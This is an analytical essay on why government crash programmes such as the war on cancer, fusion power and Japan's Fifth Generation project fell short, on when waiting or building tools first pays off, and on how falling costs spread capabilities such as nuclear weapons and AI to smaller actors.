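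Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the ministry wanted to fund basic research that would benefit everyone, and never aimed for commercial results. That may be what officials intended, but McCarthy had already complained that the level of intelligence and the applications were ill-defined, and without a definite target nobody can say how far the project fell short. Computers did later learn to answer everyday questions, but through neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, running on chips originally developed for video games. No sponsor could have bought those chips or that much digital text in 1982.

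### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. That December Congress passed the National Cancer Act, which authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. Some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth anniversary.

Combinations of drugs were already curing some children with leukaemia and some adults with Hodgkin's disease, so there was some reason for hope. But researchers did not yet know how most cancers begin. Many suspected viruses, and the government spent heavily on looking for them. In 1976 a team in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Later work established that most cancers arise from damage to the patient's own genes, and that this damage differs from one cancer to another.

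One type of leukaemia shows how long it could take to turn this understanding into a treatment. Researchers noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients' cells in 1960, linked it to a faulty enzyme in the 1980s, and had an approved drug against that enzyme in 2001. The age-adjusted American death rate from all cancers kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades. Much of that fall came from people smoking less, which didn't depend on a cure.

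Congress also pressed for a management style that did not suit the problem. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, note that the campaign relied more than usual on contracts, which specify results and deadlines, and less on open-ended research grants. A contract works well when both sides know what the contractor must produce. In 1971 nobody could have written a contract for the leukaemia drug, because nobody knew about the enzyme.

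### Controlled fusion

Fusion combines light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. Governments have tried to generate power this way since the early 1950s. The British physicist John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need in 1955. In the form that researchers now use for the easiest fuel, a mixture of two kinds of hydrogen, the condition is roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

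where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is their temperature and τ is how long the fuel keeps its heat. The physics of fusion itself was well understood, but hot fuel escaped from magnetic fields much faster than early designers had expected. Experimenters raised the product more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 1997 a European machine briefly produced about two thirds as much fusion power as the heating power it absorbed.

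As of 2026, no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022, an American laser laboratory passed the break-even point when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the whole system used far more energy than it produced. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building ITER, a much larger magnetic fusion machine, in France. In 2006 they expected to start it in 2016 for about €5 billion. Under the plan announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and operation with the fuel needed for full power in 2039, at a cost above €20 billion.

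Fusion's supporters reply that governments never paid for a real crash programme. In 1976 American planners described several possible budgets and warned that the lowest might never produce a practical reactor. Spending later fell below even that level. Mowery and colleagues show that the Department of Energy's total research budget fell from over $10 billion around 1980 to under $4 billion in the late 1990s, in 1992 dollars. More money would probably have brought larger machines sooner, but some of what those machines needed did not exist.

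Stronger magnets are the best example. At a fixed ratio of fuel pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, discovered in 1987, belongs to a family of materials that can carry large currents in much stronger fields than older superconductors can. Manufacturers took decades to turn these brittle ceramics into long, flexible tape. In 2021 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and its partners at MIT used the tape to build a large magnet with a field of 20 tesla. The company is building a fusion machine much smaller than ITER and, as of early 2026, planned to start it in 2027. A power station would also need materials that withstand years of neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium, the scarcer of the two fuels.

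### Sorting the causes

| Project | Missing technology or knowledge | Rival technology | Management and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference Engine No. 1 | Perhaps a cheap way to make thousands of precise parts | None | Main cause: the dispute with Clement and the loss of funding |
| Nuclear aircraft | A light, high-performance reactor | Main cause of cancellation: ballistic missiles | Eight objectives in nine years |
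| Fifth Generation | A method for common-sense reasoning | Ordinary microprocessors | Vague aims |
| War on cancer | Main cause: how cancers arise and differ | None | Contracts for results that nobody could schedule |
| Fusion | Main cause: control of hot fuel, strong magnets, durable materials | Cheaper sources of electricity | Shrinking budgets, and delays at ITER |

The fusion and cancer projects lacked different kinds of prerequisites. Fusion researchers could measure how far they were from their goal and name much of what they still needed, so a sponsor could pay for it directly. Cancer researchers in 1971 could not have listed what they needed, so a sponsor could only fund biology broadly and wait. Someone who wanted a nuclear weapon in 1930 would have been in a similar position.

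### Why the Moon landing is a poor model

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Richard Nelson, the economist who devised the fighter prototype example, asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not teach poor children in its cities to read well. He argued that money and political will were only part of the answer. Engineers knew roughly how to reach the Moon, but nobody had a reliable method for teaching these children to read, and people disagreed about what would count as success.

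In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, proposed three rules for judging whether research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes them:

1. The technology itself must embody most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine protects people even when a badly organized health system delivers it.
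2. People must be able to judge the results by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already works.

Vaccination meets all three rules, but teaching children to read does not, because no method has become dominant and there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective over a century. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz advises sponsors to present the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

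The Manhattan Project would have failed the third rule when Roosevelt approved the broad programme in June 1942, because nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction. But the project relied on well-tested physics, so the rule seems too strict for a goal that scientists can analyse from known laws. Sarewitz and Nelson meant the rule for social problems, where such laws are rare. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) regard the rules as a broad heuristic and suggest using them for early screening in a longer process of choosing technologies.

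Mowery and colleagues argue that the Manhattan and Apollo projects are poor models for tackling climate change, although many politicians have wanted to copy them. In both, the government developed a specific solution and was effectively its only customer. Low-carbon technologies need millions of buyers, from power companies to dairy farmers. Early versions must also compete with equipment that decades of use have made cheaper and more reliable, and with fossil fuels whose prices leave out the damage from emissions. A government laboratory could therefore meet all its technical targets without reducing emissions.

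They do want governments to spend heavily on technology. One model they favor is American support for computing after 1945, when several agencies paid for different approaches and the armed forces bought early products at high prices. Those sales helped manufacturers improve reliability and cut costs until civilian customers wanted the products too.

McCarthy objected to the Apollo model for a different reason. He wrote that Apollo's managers could start with a fairly precise plan and cut everything outside it, but that this would be disastrous when nobody can tell which research will matter. His objection applies less well to the Manhattan Project, whose managers pursued several approaches at once in case some failed. A sponsor facing an uncertain technical problem can still learn from that strategy, even if the difficulty of getting new technology adopted makes the project a poor guide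 to climate policy.

### What failed programmes leave behind

Defenders of failed programmes often point to the tools and trained people those programmes produced. The search for human cancer viruses found few, but it produced methods that researchers soon needed to study AIDS. In 1976 scientists at the National Cancer Institute found a substance that keeps human T cells, a type of immune cell, growing in the laboratory. In 1983, two years after doctors first described AIDS, a French team detected HIV in cultured T cells through the activity of an enzyme that biologists had discovered while studying tumour viruses. Detecting HIV would probably have taken longer without the earlier work.

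The evidence from the nuclear aircraft is more mixed. The Atomic Energy Commission told GAO that the programme's work on shielding and heat-resistant materials was of great value to the space effort, but that nobody could calculate the savings. The Commission had supplied nearly half of the money, so it had an interest in reporting benefits. A more specific legacy is the 1954 molten-fuel reactor at Oak Ridge. Its engineers developed the idea into a second experimental reactor in the 1960s, and China started a small reactor of the same general type in 2023. But the 1954 experiment cost about $4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the programme's total, so a sponsor who wanted molten-fuel reactors could have funded it without funding an aircraft.

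The Fifth Generation project's main legacy may have been the people it trained and connected. Tick, who worked there, reports that it produced several professors and an unusually large number of PhDs for a Japanese research organization, and that it got engineers from rival companies talking to one another. He calls these opinions unsubstantiated. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks its greatest effect abroad was on how governments organized their own research. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agrees that it spread knowledge but doubts that it is a model for later projects.

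### Explaining failure after the event

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo better than most programmes that failed, which makes concentrated effort look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 crash programmes succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. They will remember 18 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that such programmes work 69% of the time instead of 20%. A list of famous failures has the opposite bias, so the five cases here can illustrate causes of failure but can't show how common each cause is.

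Anyone can also blame a failure on missing prerequisites after the fact. If the Manhattan Project had stopped during its technical setbacks of mid-1944, historians could have given that explanation, but the project continued and had its first bombs ready a year later.

The claim that a project failed because it lacked a particular technology or resource is more convincing when someone identified the gap in advance, as McCarthy did, when progress followed soon after the gap was filled, or when a later test could have proved the claim wrong. The measurements of Clement's parts were such a test, and they counted against the claim that Victorian machining was too crude. Forecasts also need checking, since the experts who reviewed the nuclear aircraft in 1948 were too optimistic.

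### Signs that a sponsor could have seen

A working core makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In 1832, Clement assembled a section of the first Difference Engine with about 2,000 parts. That section still works, but the full machine was never finished. A working core is also weak evidence if it leaves out the hard part of the problem. Doctors could cure some cancers in 1971, but this was poor evidence that they could cure the rest. Similarly, running a jet engine on the ground with a heavy reactor beside it did little to show that the Air Force could build a useful nuclear-powered bomber.

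A single customer with a clear test of success also helps, if the customer knows what it wants. In December 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Defense Department how much a nuclear aircraft would be worth to the military, and it did not receive an answer until March 1951. Sponsors can also check how much of the budget goes to the hardest step. By July 1959 the nuclear aircraft programme had built an $8 million facility for testing its engine in an aircraft, but three years later it had been useful only for storage.

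Progress by a rival technology may be the easiest warning sign to see, but a programme's own managers may find it the hardest to act on. In March 1955 the Air Force issued a formal requirement for a nuclear-powered bomber to enter service in 1963. By then its crash programme for the Atlas missile, which could reach the same targets in about half an hour, was already a year old.

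## When is it better to build the tools first, or to wait?

Waiting can be the faster way to reach a goal if the work is long, its tools are improving quickly, and anyone who starts early can't switch to better tools later. Otherwise it usually makes more sense to start, either on the goal itself or on a tool that would make it much easier.

### Postponing a long calculation

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, all astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out when a researcher should put off a calculation. They assumed that the researcher can afford one computer, and that the computing power the money will buy doubles every 18 months. Suppose the job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months before buying, the job is finished after

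F = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

A longer wait adds to the first term and reduces the second, which is the running time. The total is smallest at the point where another month of waiting would cut the running time by exactly one month. That happens when the running time has fallen to

18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months

A job that would take less than 26 months should therefore start at once. A longer job should wait until new computers could do it in 26 months, which means a wait of

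s = 26 × ln(N/26) months

For a job of 60 months, the best wait is about 22 months:

| Wait before buying | Running time | Job finished after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 37.8 months | 49.8 months |
| 21.7 months | 26.0 months | 47.7 months |
| 36 months | 15.0 months | 51.0 months |
| 60 months | 6.0 months | 66.0 months |

The researcher finishes a year earlier by waiting almost two years to start. The exact wait matters little, since starting at any time between month 12 and month 36 means finishing within three and a half months of the earliest possible date.

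A wrong guess about the rate of progress matters more. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same rate but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Part of the trend had already ended. According to *Mind the hubris* (2022), it became apparent after 2006 that the energy efficiency of chips no longer kept pace with their number of transistors. If computing power per dollar doubles every 36 months instead of 18, the threshold rises to 52 months. The best wait for the 60-month job is then only seven and a half months and saves about half a month. A researcher who waited 22 months, expecting the faster rate, would finish after 61 months, later than by starting immediately.

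The result also depends on the laboratory buying only once. A laboratory that can afford a newer machine and move a half-finished job to it has no reason to leave the old one idle.

### Leaving for another star

The same reasoning applies more strictly to a spacecraft, because it can't change its engines after it has left. A later, faster ship may overtake travellers who leave too early. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy published a "wait calculation" for interstellar travel in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, using the example of a journey to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. He showed that, at a steady rate of growth, one departure date leads to an earlier arrival than any other.

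If the speed of spacecraft grows by a fraction g each year, the best time to leave is when the journey would take about 1/g years. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 km/s, would need about 106,000 years to travel six light years. If speeds grew by 1% a year from that level, travellers should wait about 700 years and then make the trip in 100. At 2% a year, they should wait about 380 years and travel for 50. A difference of one percentage point moves the departure date by more than 300 years, and nobody can forecast growth that accurately over centuries.

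Travellers who always expect a better ship may never leave, even once further delay would make them arrive later. Kennedy called this problem an "incentive trap". He also thought an unforeseen leap in technology was unlikely to justify a longer wait.

Spacecraft speeds have not grown at either rate. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is still the fastest spacecraft leaving the solar system.

### Who improves the tools while everyone waits?

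In both calculations, tools improve without any effort from the person waiting. That was nearly true for an astronomer buying a computer in 1999, because millions of other customers were paying for faster chips, but it isn't true of starships, which have no other customers.

A sponsor considering waiting should therefore find out who else is paying for the tools. Suppose the researcher with the 60-month job is a large customer, and computers would improve only half as fast without those purchases. If the researcher stops buying while waiting, the doubling time becomes 36 months, and waiting saves about half a month instead of a year.

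People also learn from early attempts which tools they need. German rocket engineers found the V-2's faults by flying it, and laboratories can sequence genomes cheaply today because an earlier project paid for the reference sequence. If everyone had waited for the cheap method, it would have come later or not at all. But a small trial can reveal a missing tool at a fraction of the cost of a full-scale attempt, and the sponsor can still delay the large commitment.

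### When a tool repays the time spent on it

Someone can also build the missing tool instead of waiting for it. Suppose a job would take N years with present tools, and a new tool would take T years to build and make the job k times as fast. Building the tool first takes T + N/k years in total, which is quicker than starting directly if

T < N × (1 − 1/k)

For a ten-year job, a tool that triples the speed of the work is worth building if building it takes less than 6.7 years. For a tool that makes the work ten times faster, the limit is nine years. A tool that takes longer to build than the job would take without it cannot save time on a single job, however much it speeds up the work.

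A tool that costs more than it saves on one job may still save money if many people need it. Suppose each of many laboratories has a job that costs $2 million, and a $30 million tool would cut that to $400,000. Each laboratory would save $1.6 million, so none has a reason to build the tool alone, but the combined savings would exceed the tool's cost once 19 laboratories used it.

### Impatient and far-sighted choices

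People often have to choose tools before they know everything they will want to make. Fink and colleagues used collections of words, recipes and software to show how the value of a component changes. They also used these collections to compare two ways of choosing which component to acquire next. An impatient developer takes whichever component adds the most products immediately. A far-sighted developer takes the one that will be most useful later, even if it is useless now. For example, an impatient child with a Lego fire station picks the firemen and their hats, which make a finished toy at once, while a far-sighted child collects axles and wheels for a fire engine.

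| Collection | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Words made from letters | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| Recipes made from ingredients | Impatient choices give about twice as many recipes | Far-sighted choices give about twice as many |
| Software made with development tools | Impatient choices are ahead by about a factor of ten | Far-sighted choices are well ahead |

Both methods did better than adding components in alphabetical order, which stood in for choosing at random. The choice between the two methods matters most for components that often change rank, such as software tools, and least for those that rarely do, such as letters.

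Fink and colleagues conclude that a new company should usually be impatient, because it needs something to sell before its money runs out. A firm that can survive a few years with little income does better by being far-sighted. They apply the same idea to poor countries that copy rich countries' industries. Such a country may get little from its investment because it lacks the other capabilities those industries need, and then it can't afford to acquire them. These conclusions are plausible, but the data cover recipes and software, not the finances of companies or countries.

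The comparison favours far-sighted choices because it ranks components by their usefulness in the complete collection. A real developer would have to forecast that usefulness, and forecasts from a small set of components can be far too low. The comparison also treats every component as equally expensive and every product as equally valuable. Someone with a single distant goal cares less about the number of products than about whether the early ones will pay for the rest of the work. The V-2 and the R-7, the rockets that led to Sputnik, met that condition because governments wanted them as weapons.

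### Project Hindsight

A sponsor who pays for tools still has to decide how closely to tie the research to the goal. In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried to measure whether research tied closely or loosely to a goal had been more useful to it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope.

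Teams of scientists and engineers examined each system for technology that its predecessor had lacked. They then traced each advance from person to person until they reached whoever first had the idea. Going back no further than 1945, they documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They thought a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many.

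The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected science, meaning research to understand nature without a particular use in mind. The Defense Department had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge, although it accounted for only about 60% of the country's spending in these areas.

Few of the tools existed in advance. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967) that 10% of the innovations had been made when the older system was designed. Many came after work on the new system had started, including about 41% of those behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II. Officials had approved Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 aircraft after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was already available. According to the final report, this happened because engineers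 judge a new design by extrapolating from their experience, and they have to extrapolate further for more advanced designs.

These findings support starting before every tool is ready, since the work prompted much of the research it needed. They also suggest that sponsors should expect the list of intermediate technologies to grow.

The most widely used scientific work fell between the extremes of directed and undirected research. It included information theory, the transistor, rocket propulsion and parts for inertial guidance. Most of this research was not tied to any one weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail which problems were holding up the design engineers. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so a sponsor who charged an event's whole cost to a single weapon would have undervalued the event.

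### TRACES and the length of the window

Hindsight alarmed supporters of basic science, including the National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds much of it. The foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a chemical technique for studying unstable molecules.

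TRACES followed events as far back as the 1850s. It traced ferrites, which early computers used for memory, from crystal chemistry in 1895 to their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of all the events it found were "non-mission" research, which is roughly what Hindsight called undirected.

Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). They give the share of each kind of TRACES event that had already happened at various times before the innovation:

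| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research | Mission-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

An investigator who looked back only 20 years would miss 70% of the non-mission events but 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of 100 events in the TRACES proportions, 70 would be non-mission, and a 20-year window would include 21 of them. It would also include between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. With a ten-year window, it would fall to between 26% and 48%.

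Hindsight's window was often closer to ten years than 20. Work on the Bullpup missile began in 1954, nine years after the cut-off, and work on the Hound Dog began in 1956. Hindsight estimated that results from directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected results took 20 or more. A study with that cut-off would miss most of the undirected work even if every weapon depended on it.

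The window can't explain the whole difference, because even with the shortest window, the non-mission share is far above Hindsight's 0.3%. Another reason is that Hindsight mostly compared weapons with earlier ones of the same kind, such as the Minuteman II with the Minuteman I, whereas the TRACES innovations were new products. Each TRACES team also classified events in its own way, and Hindsight's teams might have classified some of the same research differently.

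Both sponsors also had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department wanted better weapons for its money, and the National Science Foundation needed a case for basic research. Pirtle and Moore recount that the foundation and the White House's science office objected when a draft of Hindsight's first report called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The Defense Department changed the passage to emphasize that science contributed most when it was directed at a need.

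### Later attempts to settle the question

The Army sponsored a smaller version of Hindsight in 2004. In *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) summarize its results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They identified 134 critical events, most of them late in development. Some were management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine for the tank.

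Lyons and colleagues warn against concluding that basic research doesn't matter. Like Hindsight, they counted only what improved a weapon over its predecessor. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to early twentieth-century quantum theory and found critical events along the way. They compare early research to prospecting and later development to mining, which can't begin until someone has found a deposit.

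Pirtle and Moore defend how far back Hindsight looked. In its data, the number of events falls steadily beyond five years before a system was developed, so they doubt that looking further back would have added many. They predict that a new study of mature technologies, 50 years later, would reach much the same result. That is a reasonable guess about engineering events, but it doesn't rule out an earlier cluster of scientific ones, like the one TRACES found between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

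Counting events also treats them all as equal. One of Hindsight's few events from basic science, as Pirtle and Moore acknowledge, was the transistor, which changed almost every later weapon. A count can show where most of the work took place, but not what would have been impossible without a particular discovery.

Their suggestion that the two studies complement each other is the most convincing reading. Mature technologies improve mainly through directed engineering, while new ones depend more on science done for other purposes. The nuclear weapon and the satellite fit this pattern. Physicists discovered fission without looking for a weapon, whereas most of what Sputnik needed came from engineers working on rockets.

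### Finding the missing tool

If a sponsor can't pay for every kind of research, it helps to know which tool would make the most difference. *Bottleneck analysis* means working backwards from a goal, listing the steps, and estimating how much of the cost or time each one accounts for. If a step makes up a share p of the cost and a new tool makes it k times cheaper, the total falls to

1 − p + p/k

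of its former level. Making a step ten times cheaper cuts the total by 81% if that step was nine tenths of the cost, but by only 9% if it was one tenth.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, acted on this kind of reasoning before the Javelin existed. It wanted an anti-tank missile that could form a heat image of its target, which required a grid of infrared detectors that could view a whole scene at once. DARPA's Tankbreaker programme paid for the design of such grids, and Lyons and colleagues say the programme played a significant part in the Javelin's development.

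Many missing tools have no funder like DARPA. They need more engineering than a university laboratory can do and offer too little profit to attract a company. In 2020 the scientists Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed *focused research organisations* to build them. These are non-profit teams with full-time staff, typically tens of millions of dollars, and about five years to build one tool or dataset that other researchers can use.

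One of the earliest, E11 Bio, works on mapping the connections between neurons. In 2024 a consortium published a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons through microscope images, but people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many. At the same rate, correcting a map of it would take more than 16,000 person-years, and probably far more, because mouse neurons are larger. Faster microscopes alone wouldn't reduce that work.

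E11 Bio therefore set out to reduce the errors by making each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, which works like a barcode. If the software loses a neuron at a gap in the images, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. In September 2025 the team reported that barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times as accurate. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. This improved the step that mattered most, but the method still had to work at a far larger scale. Focused research organisations are too new and too few for anyone to know whether they produce tools more cheaply than ordinary grants do.

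### Choosing between the three

Going straight for the goal makes most sense when the remaining work is short compared with the time tools take to improve, when delay would do great harm, or when people can only find out what is missing by trying. American officials in 1942 believed that even a few months' delay might be fatal, so waiting for cheaper ways to enrich uranium would have been a poor choice.

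Building a tool first makes the most sense when one step accounts for most of the cost, someone can describe a tool that would reduce that cost, and other people will use the tool too. Without a clear description of the tool, a sponsor can only fund a broad area of science, as happened with cancer research in 1971.

Waiting is best when other people are already paying to improve the tools, starting early would lock the project into poor ones, and reaching the goal later would be worth nearly as much. It is a bad choice when everyone with an interest in the goal is waiting for the others to improve the tools.

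A sponsor can also combine the three by starting on a small scale and delaying only the expensive part. The US Navy did this with two of the sea mines studied in Project Hindsight. It kept a small, steady development effort going and began production only after a prototype had worked. The research events behind those mines were spread fairly evenly over the years, without the late rush that Lance and the Minuteman II needed.

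## Who can reach a goal once it has become easier?

As a goal becomes easier, actors with less money can reach it. In the halving model, a follower with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches the goal h × log₂(k) years after the leader, where h is the number of years it takes for the difficulty to halve. A follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget would have to wait for about ten more halvings.

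| Follower's budget | Wait if difficulty halves every ten years | Wait if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 33 years | 3.3 years |
| A hundredth | 66 years | 6.6 years |
| A thousandth | 100 years | 10 years |
| A millionth | 199 years | 20 years |

An actor with a millionth of the budget waits only twice as long as one with a thousandth, so when difficulty falls quickly, even very small actors reach the goal soon after the first actor does.

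The formula assumes that the follower faces the same task as the leader at a lower price. But the follower's task may be easier because the leader has already shown what works, or harder if the leader restricts sales of equipment or the follower lacks skilled people.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Many experts have expected nuclear weapons to spread roughly as the model predicts. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialized countries would have little difficulty making them. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, later said that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, compares such forecasts with the 17 cases in which a country's leaders clearly decided to build a bomb:

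| Projects begun | Number | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Iran's case, one of the later ten, was still undecided when he wrote. He warns that every list of past projects is unreliable, but says other lists show the same trend.

The fall in the success rate is probably not due to chance. If ten successes were distributed at random among 17 projects, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all seven early projects succeeded. The evidence that projects became slower is weaker, because it comes from three countries. North Korea took 29 years by his count, and the other two averaged about 11.

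In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames management. He argues that the early projects succeeded because scientists and engineers controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects took place in countries where a ruler could easily overrule experts and reward loyalty over expertise. He treats China as an exception because General Nie Rongzhen protected the project's experts from political interference. China tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its target.

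He also rejects two other explanations. International inspections were too weak before the 1991 Gulf War to explain a slowdown that had begun much earlier. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed had a higher average income than those that succeeded. He estimates that Iraq spent about a billion dollars without producing any highly enriched uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, puts Iraq's spending at many billions, or 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme.

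Bad management doesn't explain every failure. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons project under American pressure, and Israeli aircraft bombed Syria's suspected nuclear reactor in 2007.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studies the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and argues that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help. Fourteen countries developed centrifuges with very few people and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Many countries that could make centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon.

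Kemp counts countries that mastered a key technology, while Hymans counts countries that tried to build a bomb. If the capable, well-run countries mostly stopped trying after 1970, the success rate could fall even while the task became easier for everyone. Suppose that well-run countries succeed in 90% of early attempts and badly run ones in 20%, and that better technology later raises these rates to 100% and 30%. If well-run countries make nine tenths of the early attempts, 83% of all early attempts succeed. If they make only a tenth of the later attempts, the overall rate falls to 37%.

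Kemp also accepts part of Hymans's argument. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that running a research programme is still hard, and that this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp's evidence is more useful for judging what a competent government could do if it wanted a bomb, and Hymans's for predicting how long the governments that actually try will take. Cheaper machine tools and published science reduce most of the difficulty, but they don't make a government listen to its engineers. That requirement has no halving time, so the model underestimates the difficulty for followers that don't meet it.

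### Skills that people can lose

A follower may also lack tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design depends heavily on such knowledge. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

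Their main evidence is how long it took to copy the American atomic bomb. Soviet designers had a detailed description of it by June 1945, but they needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also began by trying to copy the bomb, and took longer than the original project.

These delays are a poor measure of tacit knowledge because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. The British case is some evidence against their argument, since Britain had scientists with practical experience from Los Alamos and still finished after the Soviet Union.

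Their argument that a technology can be lost is stronger. When they interviewed American weapons designers, only a few dozen were fully experienced, and the number was falling as people retired. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgement. If a country stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, it would keep the textbooks but would have to relearn the skills much as the original inventors first learned them. Background technology can therefore shrink, and a goal can become harder again. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of skill among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

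MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly, and they don't claim that disarmament would be permanent.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for missing laboratory experience. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups for eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

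AI may still have helped the participants. Experts had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

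Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills better by watching than by reading. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it normally depends on training from an experienced person. Eight weeks of practice evidently replaced some of that training.

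AI helped novices more when the work took place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two results suggest that AI lowers barriers of written knowledge faster than those of practical skill. Both barriers may have fallen since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

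### Wider access and better performance in AI

When the cost of a technology falls, followers can reach what the leader already has, but the leader can also go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. They write the performance that an investment of i dollars buys in year t as

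p = f_t(i)

where f_t rises over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. If p is fixed, the necessary investment falls, so more people can afford that level of performance. If i is fixed, p rises, so the leader can train a better model for the same money.

The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. Over the same period, the largest developers moved on to models that nobody could have trained in 2017.

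Recent estimates for language models vary widely. The last two columns below show the halving time each estimate implies and how long an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget would have to wait.

| What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Halving time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from better methods alone (usual estimates) | 3 to 4 times | 6 to 8 months | 5 to 6.6 years |
| Training, from better methods alone (highest estimate) | 60 times | 2 months | 1.7 years |
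| Using a model, first estimate | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Using a model, second estimate | 9 to 900 times | 1 to 4 months | 1 to 3.1 years |

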